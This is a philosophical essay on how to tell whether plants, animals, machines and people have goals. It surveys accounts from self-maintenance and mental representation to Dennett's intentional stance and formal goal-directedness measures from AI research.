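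Hverven and Netland discuss a reply to such cases by the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo. He and his colleagues leave it open whether tornadoes and candle flames count as self-maintaining individuals. But they see no sign that these things can adaptively regulate how they interact with their surroundings by changing what they do when conditions threaten them. The bacteria that Lee and McShea recorded can, because they change how they swim when the chemicals around them change. A flame doesn't move to another candle when its wax runs low, and a hurricane crosses cold water if the surrounding winds carry it there.

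Regulation is similar to persistence, which failed to exclude the ball in the bowl, but requiring both regulation and self-maintenance excludes the ball, the flame and the thermostat. The flame maintains itself without regulating anything. The thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, but its own existence doesn't depend on that temperature. The ball returns to the bottom of the bowl, but it would last just as long on the floor. The plant on the windowsill meets both requirements, because it adjusts its growth to the direction of the light and the light keeps it alive. Light therefore counts as the plant's goal, but the shadow does not.

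This is probably the best version of the view that goals are beneficial results, but it doesn't obviously account for reproduction, which uses an animal's resources for something other than itself. The bee's sting is a problem here too, for the same reason. The view would also attribute goals to a robot that mined metal, replaced its own worn parts and stayed away from danger. Many people would accept that, but Rand could accept it only if she was willing to call the robot alive.

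Some writers draw a bolder conclusion from self-maintenance. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) reject the view, customary since Kant, that observers project purposes onto organisms. Hverven and Netland separate two claims that such writers make. The first is that an organism's parts and the whole produce each other, so that the organism is the purpose of its own activity. The second is that this purpose in some sense exists for the organism itself, which is concerned about its own survival. Critics of Jonas say that he reads concern into a chemical process because he knows concern from his own case. That objection counts against the second claim, but the fern can have light as a goal without being concerned about anything.

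### Which comes first, benefit or the goal?

If benefit helps to identify goals, Rand faces a difficulty that has nothing to do with clouds or flames. In his letter, Binswanger explains value in terms of goals and goals in terms of benefit. With one natural addition, the explanation runs in a circle:

1. A value is something that a living thing acts toward as a goal.
2. A result is a goal only if it benefits the living thing.
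3. A result benefits a living thing if it is of value to it.

Nobody could find out whether light is a value for the fern, because they would first have to know whether it is a goal, which requires knowing whether it benefits the fern, which requires knowing whether it is a value.

Rand would reject the third line. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, she writes that the concept of value derives from the "antecedent" concept of life. On this view, to benefit a living thing is to help it survive, and people can observe survival without making a value judgment. If one fern sits on a windowsill and another in a dark cupboard, everyone can agree on which one died, whether or not they care about ferns.

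Khawaja (1995), in *BBTC, Chapter 5*, reconstructs Binswanger's argument along these lines, analysing values in terms of needs and needs in terms of what survival requires. Binswanger's own wording is sometimes circular. The definition of a goal that Khawaja quotes refers to a condition "sought for the sake of" its ability to meet survival requirements, but "for the sake of" is the phrase that needs explaining. The short definition that Thomas quotes explains goal-directed action by the survival value of past instances of "its goal." Using the word "result" instead easily repairs both definitions. A goal-directed action can then be defined, without presupposing goals or values, as a self-generated action that occurs because earlier results of the same kind helped the organism or its ancestors to survive.

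This is a good reply, but it creates two problems for Rand. If benefit means only a contribution to continued existence, then vapour benefits the cloud just as light benefits the fern, and only the conditions about mechanism and self-generated action can exclude the cloud. A neutral description of survival also does not close the gap that Huemer pointed out between "A causes B" and "B is good."

Bedau keeps the evaluative sense of benefit, so he has to answer the charge of circularity. He points out that the circle arises only for someone who also explains a thing's good by its natural function, and that there are many other theories of what is good. Even if someone held both theories, he thinks they could still be informative together, because people can grasp the idea of a purpose without first noticing that it involves value. Bedau can give this answer because he isn't trying to derive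 value from goals. Rand is trying to do that, so she can't use value to identify the goals she starts from.

A similar question arises in environmental ethics among biocentrists, who hold that every living thing deserves moral consideration. In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) considers whether their appeal to biological teleology would be better served by an organisational account than by one based on selection. A biocentrist who bases a tree's welfare on its goals can't also adopt Bedau's view that its goals depend partly on its welfare. An organisational account at least lets them identify the tree's goals by studying how it maintains itself.

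Neither sense of benefit fits Huemer's alcoholic. Binswanger argues in his letter that every pursuit either aids a person's life or drains it. He also argues that calling something a value because a person desires it is circular, since in Rand's theory desires come from earlier value judgments. That may show that the drink is bad for the alcoholic, but it doesn't show that he isn't seeking it. If he knocks over a lamp on his way to the bottle, anyone can tell that reaching the bottle was his goal and knocking over the lamp was not, without considering what either will do to his health.

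## Having the result in view: desire, intention and habit

The alcoholic's goal is easy to recognise because he wants alcohol and thinks there is some in the bottle. He neither wants nor expects to break the lamp. His case suggests that a system can have a result as its goal only if something in the system represents, or stands for, that result, even if the result never comes about. In people, the obvious candidates for such representations are desires, together with beliefs about how to satisfy them.

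The British philosopher Andrew Woodfield worked out a view of this kind in *Teleology* (1976). In simplified form, his view is that a creature does B for the sake of G when it does B because it wants G and believes that B leads to G.

This condition covers the cases the others handled badly. The woman on the roof has a goal even though no past success explains her climb, and the alchemist can want the philosopher's stone even though it doesn't exist. People who start something and soon drop it have goals too. Okasha points out that they are neither persistent nor plastic, and he thinks philosophers count their behaviour as goal-directed only because it comes from a mental representation of a goal.

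Someone can do something because of a desire without doing it in order to satisfy that desire. Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't let go in order to be rid of the man. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how a desire must cause an action for the action to be done in order to satisfy it.

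Huemer's position is close to Woodfield's. He ties aims to conscious intentions and, in discussing Rand's indestructible robot, ties values to desire, feeling or moral belief. This view would damage Rand's argument even if she could exclude the rock because, as Huemer points out, creatures with purposes often have purposes other than staying alive. Many people want pleasure for its own sake, and Rand herself often described people as aiming at their own destruction. But consciousness is an additional requirement, since a theory can require a goal to be represented without requiring anyone to be aware of the representation.

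### When a representation explains the movement

Suppose someone paints the word "faster" on the 100-kilogram rock and pushes it over the edge. The rock now carries a representation of a result it will soon reach, but it would roll the same way if the word were "slower". The American philosopher Fred Dretske made a similar point in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) about a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would break whatever they meant. Dretske argued that a representation counts as a reason for behaviour only if its content (what it represents) helps explain the movement.

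Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain how Dretske thought an animal could meet this requirement. He starts with indication, which is little more than reliable correlation. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year and, in a dry region, that a lot of rain fell that year. The rock's speed also indicates how far it has dropped. If nothing slows the rock, a speed of 11.8 metres per second indicates a drop of 10 metres, and 16.7 indicates a drop of 20. Because indication is so common, Dretske says that an indicator represents something only if it has the function of indicating it. The metal strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer wired it to the heater for that reason.

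Training can wire up a rat much as an engineer wires up a device. When a light goes on in the rat's cage, it produces a state in the rat's brain that at first has no effect on its paws. Pressing a lever brings food only while the light is on. After the rat has happened to press at the right time and been fed often enough, the brain state begins to cause pressing. It came to do so because it indicated that the light was on, so what it indicates helps explain why the rat is now wired to press.

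Lockery and Stich illustrate this kind of explanation with a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door on warm days. The thermostat's bending strip switches on the motor, which explains why the door opened this afternoon but not why anyone connected a thermostat to it. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Dretske calls the bending of the strip a triggering cause and whatever led to the connection a structuring cause, and he thinks the content of a representation matters to the structuring cause. He treats desire similarly. On his account, hunger is a state in which food strengthens whatever behaviour has just produced it, and the rat presses for food because food strengthened its pressing.

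Because this account relies on the past, it shares a difficulty with Wright's. An accidental duplicate of the trained rat would press as soon as the light came on, but its brain state would represent nothing. The account also fits the woman on the roof poorly, since she may have learned about the barrel from a neighbour's remark an hour ago. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske has described a kind of representation that is useful in the study of animals but lacks necessary features of human thought. They suspect that several kinds of representation exist and that theorists go wrong by treating conscious human thought as the model for all of them.

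### Results foreseen but not intended

Even a person can represent a result without having it as a goal. The thirsty woman, for example, may know that the floorboards will creak. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman considers a man who intends to run a marathon and knows it will wear down his shoes. Bratman denies that the runner intends to wear them down, and he identifies three things that an intention does and a mere expectation does not.

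Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. The runner has to work out how to train, how to get to the start and when to eat, but not how to wear down his shoes. He also has to avoid plans that conflict with what he intends. Having decided to run on Sunday, he can't agree to be at a wedding two hundred miles away at the same time, but he can accept a friend's offer of harder soles. Finally, he adjusts his actions to achieve what he intends. If he falls behind his planned pace, he speeds up, but if he notices at mile twenty that the shoes look almost new, he doesn't start to drag his feet. This last point resembles Powers's test for a controlled quantity, since the runner corrects for disturbances to his pace but not to the wear on his shoes.

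The marks help distinguish a goal from a side effect even when the side effect is welcome. Suppose the runner's sister has promised him new shoes once these wear out. He now wants them to wear out and believes that running will do it, but the wear is still a side effect, because he would have run anyway and doesn't look for rough pavement. It becomes a goal if he starts choosing gravel routes to wear the shoes out.

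Many philosophers also count means as intended, even when nobody wants them for their own sake. Bratman uses two bomber pilots to show why this can matter. One plans to kill the children in a school because he thinks the terror will make the enemy surrender. The other plans to destroy an arms factory and knows that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Suppose each pilot is considering a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The first pilot has to reject it because it would spoil his plan, but the second has no such reason to reject it. According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a foreseen harm that would be wrong to cause intentionally.

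The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the first pilot doesn't strictly need the children to be dead. He only needs people to believe they are until the war ends, so perhaps their deaths are a side effect too. This seems wrong by Bratman's marks of intention. The pilot can't make the children seem dead without killing them, so he has to plan how to kill them, and he will return if they survive the first raid. But Bennett's argument shows that it can be hard to describe a goal exactly, even when the agent has it clearly in mind.

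Bratman's account works best for creatures that make plans and reason from them. It is much less clear how it applies to a cat, which probably doesn't check whether its intentions are consistent.

### Putting rats off their food

A rat can't report what it has in mind when it presses a lever. It may press because it expects food, or food may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses without representing what follows. Both explanations predict that a hungry rat will press.

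Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate them. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type regardless of what they did. In one experiment the rats received the two foods on different days, and in another the foods alternated within each session. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, which put the rats off it. The control group got the same treatment with the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

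In both experiments, the rats that had been put off the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. A later test, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The main test had to leave out the food. If pressing had still delivered the nauseating food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing had bad consequences. Without food, the aversion could affect their pressing only if they had learned earlier that pressing produced that particular food. The control group was also needed, because a rat that had recently been ill might press less whatever it had eaten. So the fall in pressing is good evidence that the rats represented the result and that this representation helped to control what they did.

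The experiment also poses a problem for accounts that locate the goal in the past. Both groups had learned to press because it got them the same kind of food under the same conditions. They now behaved differently because the food had lost its appeal for only one group.

Okasha reports two criteria that Dickinson later proposed for goal-directed action. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, as in the devaluation test. It must also be sensitive to the causal relation between the action and the outcome. If an experimenter makes food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Wayne Hershberger's 1986 experiment with chicks shows how an animal can fail to meet the second criterion. He made a food bowl move away at twice a chick's speed when the chick approached, and come closer at twice its speed when the chick retreated.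 A chick could therefore reach the food by walking away from it, but the chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl.

Okasha thinks the second criterion is too demanding. An animal that can learn how its rewards depend on its actions can reason about means in fairly complex ways, but acting from something like a belief and a desire may require much less. A chick that runs after food may therefore want the food even if it fails this criterion.

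### When practice turns into habit

In a later study, published in 1982, Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once he made them averse to the food, but rats that had made 500 did not. The usual interpretation is that long practice had turned the action into a habit that the sight of the lever triggered directly.

The habitual rat presses because pressing brought food in the past, so on Wright's account it still presses for the sake of food. But on a representational account, it no longer presses for the sake of anything, though an observer might see no difference in its behaviour. Similarly, a man might flip a light switch during a power cut that he knows about. He isn't trying to light the room, but he flips the switch out of habit because doing so has so often worked before.

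Brain experiments support the idea that the two kinds of control are distinct. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), rats with damage to one part of the medial prefrontal cortex behaved habitually even after little training. By contrast, rats with damage to a neighbouring part still responded to a change in the food's value after heavy training.

But the amount of practice is a poor guide to when a habit forms. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues found that this sensitivity even seemed to grow. They rewarded rats after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing earned more food. When food becomes available only after a certain time, extra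 presses gain very little. Dickinson thought that habits form more easily then because the rat has less experience of its pressing making a difference.

Rats do form habits in some set-ups. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) describes an experiment in which rats had two levers, each paired with different signals. After training, the experimenters gave some of the rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to put them off the sugar pellets they had been earning. When pressing produced no pellets, the rats with the aversion pressed as much as the others, and both groups still chose the lever that matched the signal. Once pellets returned, the rats with the aversion pressed less. So they did dislike the pellets, but the dislike had no measurable effect until they received pellets again. Their choice of lever also shows that behaviour can fit the circumstances accurately without any sign that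 the animal has the result in view.

The evidence from people is weaker. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Volunteers who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those who had trained for three days did not. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failures to produce habits by overtraining, two in attempts to repeat that experiment and three with different tasks. In 2022 Eva Pool and colleagues published a joint study by four laboratories, which also found no overall effect of longer training.

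These results show that we can't assume an action has become a habit just because someone has repeated it many times. But volunteers may watch themselves more closely in a laboratory than at home, so the results don't rule out that people have habits.

People can also keep pursuing something that has lost its value for reasons other than habit. Aenugu's doctoral thesis, *Building agency* (2027; defence date May 2026), defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent wishes to reach through its actions. In games loosely based on board games, participants chose among goals that took many moves to complete. When the goal they were pursuing became less valuable, they often stuck with it for too long. Aenugu explains this by "goal momentum", which combines a player's progress so far with the speed of that progress to estimate roughly how soon the goal will be complete. A player who is nearly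 finished may persist because the goal is so clearly in view. So failing to respond to a loss of value doesn't by itself prove that a person is acting without a goal.

### What plants and thermostats lose

Of the five cases, only the person clearly has a goal on Woodfield's analysis. The rock, the ball and the thermostat have no desires. As far as anyone knows, the plant on the windowsill has none either, so catching light is no more its goal than casting a shadow is. Huemer would accept this conclusion, but Rand could not. It is also a problem for biologists who speak of the goal of a physiological process and mean it literally.

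Woodfield tried to reduce the problem by allowing a broader concept of a goal, which applies whenever an inner state sufficiently like wanting produces the behaviour. Nagel objected that this wouldn't cover a tadpole's growth into a frog. Something in the tadpole's genes may represent the adult form, but he saw no useful sense in which it resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole, but adds that Woodfield may still be right in a different way if people call such processes goal-directed only because the processes remind them of someone trying to achieve something.

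Another option is to require less for something to count as a representation. Okasha describes one way for a system to produce goal-directed behaviour. It has an inner state that represents the goal, compares its actual condition with that state, and then changes its condition to match. None of this has to be conscious. But even a thermostat does something like this. The position of its electrical contact stands for 20 degrees, the bend of the strip stands for the present temperature, and the heater runs until the two match.

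Light from one side makes a growth hormone spread unevenly in the plant's stem, and one could say that this represents where the light is coming from. But nothing obvious in the plant represents the better-lit position it will reach. A definition of this kind could therefore give the thermostat a goal but not the plant, which would suit neither Rand nor most biologists. To include the plant and the tadpole, a defender would probably have to say that genes represent the outcomes they help to produce. Okasha notes that some philosophers have defended this claim, but that it is more controversial than saying that brain states represent things.

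The thermostat's representation is very limited. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will keep cooling a cold room, because nothing in it represents what the connected machine does. Dickinson's second criterion therefore excludes the thermostat, though it may also exclude the chicks.

Okasha's position on animal minds lies between two extremes. Davidson argued that a creature without language can't have beliefs or desires, while the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas holds that plants are literally intelligent, and Dennis Bray credits single cells with a kind of knowledge. Okasha doesn't dismiss the claims about plants and cells, but he doubts that the states involved are mental representations. He notes that clever experiments can often make apparently intelligent behaviour look rather stupid. He also gives little weight to Davidson's argument. He thinks that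 if inner representations cause much of what people do, they probably also cause some of what other animals do, since those animals share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems.

His examples show how hard it is to judge individual cases. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young, and it adjusts the display to the predator's position and movements. Carolyn Ristau, who studied the plovers, argued that the bird wants to lead the intruder away. Scrub jays delay hiding food if other birds are watching. The jumping spider *Portia* also seems to plan, since it looks over the ground and then takes a detour to its prey, even when this means losing sight of the prey on the way. But experiments showed that it follows a simple rule, turning at each moment according to whether it sees horizontal lines. Explaining the detour by the spider's desire and plan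 would have missed this rule.

Okasha would call an animal's behaviour goal-directed, in the sense that involves representations, when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. He admits that this test is vague, but doubts that anyone can replace it with exact behavioural criteria, because the link between representations and behaviour is too indirect. He also considers Daniel Dennett's view that there is no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and merely behaving as if one had them. If Dennett is wrong, and two animals could behave alike in every experiment although only one really wanted anything, we could not find out by experiment which one it was.

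## Attributing goals when they help prediction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would deny that two such animals could differ at all. In *True Believers* (1981), he argues that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it had them. If he is right, an observer can identify a goal without first establishing how it evolved, whether it benefits the creature, or whether the brain represents it.

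Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out the result from the thing's composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, he assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do, so he can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, he treats the thing as a rational agent. He works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has encountered, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. To predict that the thirsty woman will go to the kitchen, he needs to know only that she is thirsty and has seen the tap, whereas from the physical stance he would need to know the state of every muscle.

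The method works on a surprising range of things. A clam that has closed its shell stays shut until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed. A gardener in a place with late spring storms does well to plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, and that making a better path more obvious to it would protect a water pump. Dennett doesn't try to separate things that really have beliefs from things that are merely handy to describe this way, because he thinks the task would be endless or end in an arbitrary ruling. But he still has to explain why the method doesn't apply to everything.

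### The lectern and the rock

Dennett's test case is the lectern in front of him. He supposes that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern doesn't. The prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit.

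Huemer's rock is a similar case. Someone who says that the rock wants kinetic energy can predict that it will roll downhill, but they knew that before attributing the desire to it. When they use the desire to predict something new, they get it wrong. Suppose the 100-kilogram rock lies in a hollow ten centimetres deep at the edge of the 20-metre hill. Getting out would take about 98 joules, and the drop beyond would yield 19,620. An agent that wanted kinetic energy would try to get out, but the rock lies still. A defender could say that the rock wants to climb out but can't, or that it only ever wants to move to a lower spot right beside it. Either change makes the prediction correct, but only by restating ordinary mechanics in terms of desire.

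Dennett's rules for attributing desires also distinguish a clam from a rock. The observer starts with the desires a creature ought to have, such as survival, food and the avoidance of pain, and needs a special explanation to attribute harmful or bizarre ones. He can therefore predict something about a clam before he has watched one, but he has no starting point for a rock unless he can say what would be good for it. So the intentional stance, at least as Dennett describes it, already uses some idea of benefit.

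We can correctly predict where a ball in a bowl will stop, without calculating its swings, by assuming that it wants to be at the bottom. But we can predict the same thing just as quickly from the rule that loose objects settle at the lowest point they can easily reach.

### A reward for every behaviour

The problem with the lectern also arises in the mathematical study of decisions. Researchers there often represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each act in each situation. A way of behaving is optimal for a reward function if no other way would produce a larger total. The problem arises because every way of behaving is optimal for some reward function.

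The proof is short. Let π(s) be the act that a system takes in situation s, and reward exactly that act:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s)

R(s, a) = 0 otherwise

R assigns at most 1 to any act, and the system scores 1 at every step. Its total over *n* steps is *n*, the highest possible, so its behaviour is optimal for R. For the rock, R assigns 1 to rolling on a slope and 1 to lying still on the flat, so the rock scores the maximum all the way down.

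A constant reward gives the same result more simply. If every act has a reward of 0, every way of behaving has a total reward of 0, so none does better than another. The rock, the thirsty woman and a person who decides everything by tossing a coin are then all behaving optimally.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often choose badly. The machine would have to infer both a person's reward function and her "planner", the method, good or bad, by which she gets from rewards to acts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, using a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour. They also describe a planner that always picks the worst act. With such a planner, a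 rock that rolls downhill could be said to want to stay at the top.

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah, objecting to an argument about advanced AI, concluded that coherent preferences alone don't make an agent's behaviour goal-directed. Certain theorems show that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising a utility function, which scores outcomes or whole histories by how much the agent prefers them. Some people inferred that such an agent must pursue goals. But as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Like Huemer, Shah took a proposed mark of having a goal and showed that things without goals have it too.

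We might exclude the contrived rewards because they are complicated. A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, considers a robot that does nothing but twitch. A program that models the robot as maximising utility is longer than one that predicts another twitch, and it predicts no better. The same is true of the rock, because the reward function R already contains a full description of what the rock does.

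This is a good reason not to give the rock a goal, but simplicity doesn't identify the right goal for things that have one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pairing of a planner with a reward function must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The contrived pairings add only a few lines to a description of that behaviour, so they are among the shortest available. A sensible account of what she wants and where her judgement fails is probably longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds only a few lines, and the result describes a person who wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how people plan that he can't get from their behaviour alone.

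### Agents and devices

A better way to use simplicity is to compare an explanation that mentions a goal with one that doesn't. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation of this kind. In the paper, a system is an agent if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues, and a device if the observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

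They first consider some cases informally. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A goal is the simpler description for a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that the network wants to win takes only a few words.

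To get a number, they give the two hypotheses equal probability at the start and then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypothesis, and D is its probability under the device hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents head for one of the balloons and take a best move most of the time. Their devices choose each move based only on the previous move and whatever is directly in front. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its route had a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent hypothesis and about 13 in a billion under the device hypothesis, so the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that ran in circles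 for 25 steps was classified as a device. One that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough, was still classified as an agent because the balloon was so hard to get to.

The verdicts depend heavily on what the observer assumes in each hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues had the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turn back to another. When their agents couldn't change goals, the device hypothesis explained the route better. When they allowed agents to switch goals, the agent hypothesis explained it much better. Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall. They classify it as a device, though they note that one might say it wanted to avoid walls, which was not one of the four goals they had allowed. When the triangle moved at random, neither hypothesis fitted well, but it still came out as a device with a probability of 92 per cent because the calculation allows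 only those two options.

Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence. They call the answer a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. For an observer who knows some physics, the rock is clearly a device. The plant on the windowsill is probably a borderline case, like the thermostat, because "the shaded side grows faster" is about as simple as "it wants light".

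### Scoring a goal by the choices it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure a degree. Their score shows how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing blindly. In slightly simplified notation:

score = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log (1/k) ) ]

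The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the act the system takes, s is the information it has, and k is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does. The term log (1/k) is the score for guessing at random.

Each m models an agent that pursues the utility function with a certain degree of success. It is the most random way of behaving that achieves that degree of success, so it assumes nothing else about the system. The observer uses whichever m best predicts the system's behavior, so a clumsy agent can still get a positive score.

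In the main example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, each equally often. The mouse has two options, so k is 2. Logarithms are to base 2, so the score is in bits, and a blind guess contributes log₂ ½ = −1.

If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the best model predicts this with certainty. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the score is

0 − (−1) = 1 bit

If it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8:

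0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72

−0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits

If it goes toward the cheese half the time, the best model is itself a blind guess, and the score is 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn the first two scores into 0.69 and 0.19.)

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the same utility function, reversed, predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this, arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that one could give the score a minus sign.

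The measure gives a constant reward a score of 0. If every outcome is equally good, the utility function gives no reason to expect one act over another, so it predicts no better than chance. A result that the system can't affect also scores 0. If utility could depend on the acts themselves, it could reward exactly the act taken, and any system that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues say, for example, that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would be uninformative. The observer can avoid this problem by letting utility depend only on other things, such as whether the mouse has the cheese.

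The rock scores 0 if the observer's model of the hill includes the rock's height and speed but no decisions, because there is nothing to add up. But suppose he divides the descent into twenty steps, treats the rock's direction at each step as a choice between uphill and downhill, and defines utility as the rock's kinetic energy at the end. The rock always goes downhill, which yields the most kinetic energy, so it scores 1 bit per step and 20 bits in total, twenty times as much as the perfect mouse. If he instead treats the choice as one between left and right on an even slope, where both lead to the bottom at the same speed, the score for kinetic energy drops back to 0.

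A rock's direction doesn't seem to be a decision, because nothing in the rock selects it. But selection is a further condition on having a goal, one that the formula doesn't include. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the choice of variables. They advise readers to treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and they warn that a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong thing.

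The score also has trouble distinguishing a goal from results that always accompany it. Suppose the mouse leaves paw prints beside the cheese every time it gets there. A utility function that rewards paw prints beside cheese predicts the mouse's choices just as well as one that rewards getting the cheese, so both score 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an observer might tell true goals from spurious ones by changing the circumstances, but they leave this to future work. In the mouse's case, the observer could lay a floor that takes no prints.

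The measure also can't easily distinguish an end from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later result only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. If a plant's bending affects its seeds only through the light it catches, its score for light can't be lower than its score for seeds. This may be convenient for an observer who can't wait for the plant to produce seeds, but it doesn't show which of the two is the plant's goal.

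The measure improves on checking only whether a system reaches an outcome by also accounting for how many ways of behaving would reach it. MacDermott and colleagues applied it to a small grid in which an agent had to reach a corner while the wind blew it toward a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, even the best behaviour scored lower, because more ways of behaving succeeded. Similarly, if a rock would end up on the valley floor whichever way it turned, its arrival there is no evidence that the valley floor was its goal.

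### Missing cheese and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

In one of their variations on the mouse example, the grid contains no cheese, so they say that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They concede that the measure gives every mouse in this grid a score of 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so the measure rates all the mice as equally goal-directed. This seems a weak objection to the formula, since none of the mice gives any evidence of a goal. But it does expose a real limitation, because a mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores 0, as does an alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone.

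Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They grant that MacDermott and colleagues may already have excluded this case, because the stone can't affect whether it gets the cheese. Finally, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse affects the result now depends on how the observer describes the result. The rolling rock raises a similar problem, because its score depends on which of its movements the observer counts as choices.

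A more serious objection is that an observer can always add detail to the description of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, or may want to stave off hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. The mouse's past behaviour may fit both the simpler description and the more detailed one. The same problem arises with people. A tennis player may want to win without having a view about whether she wins in under two hours. Her goal is a little vague, but she clearly isn't trying to lose.

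Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other does, so the diagram of causes contains a loop and the usual calculation doesn't work. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This practical limit doesn't show that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that the absence of a measurement isn't evidence of absence.

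They doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This supports their claim that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. However, a different program, or one that analyzed how the networks processed their inputs, might have succeeded.

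Their conclusion is milder than their title. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice and don't consider them fundamentally misguided. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind each model and use it only where those assumptions are reasonable.

### Patterns that a physicist could miss

Dennett had already faced the objection that whether something has goals depends on who is observing it. He credits one version to Nozick, the philosopher who had asked Binswanger about the robot. In this version, Martians can predict everything human beings do by calculating the movements of particles. They don't need the intentional stance, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. If people have beliefs and desires only because describing them that way is useful, then for the Martians people seem to have none.

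Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they correctly predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone. They would still miss the pattern if they didn't see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or with different wording, and had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a woman who answers the telephone and learns that the caller will be home within the hour, with the boss, and will pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and every touch of the brakes.

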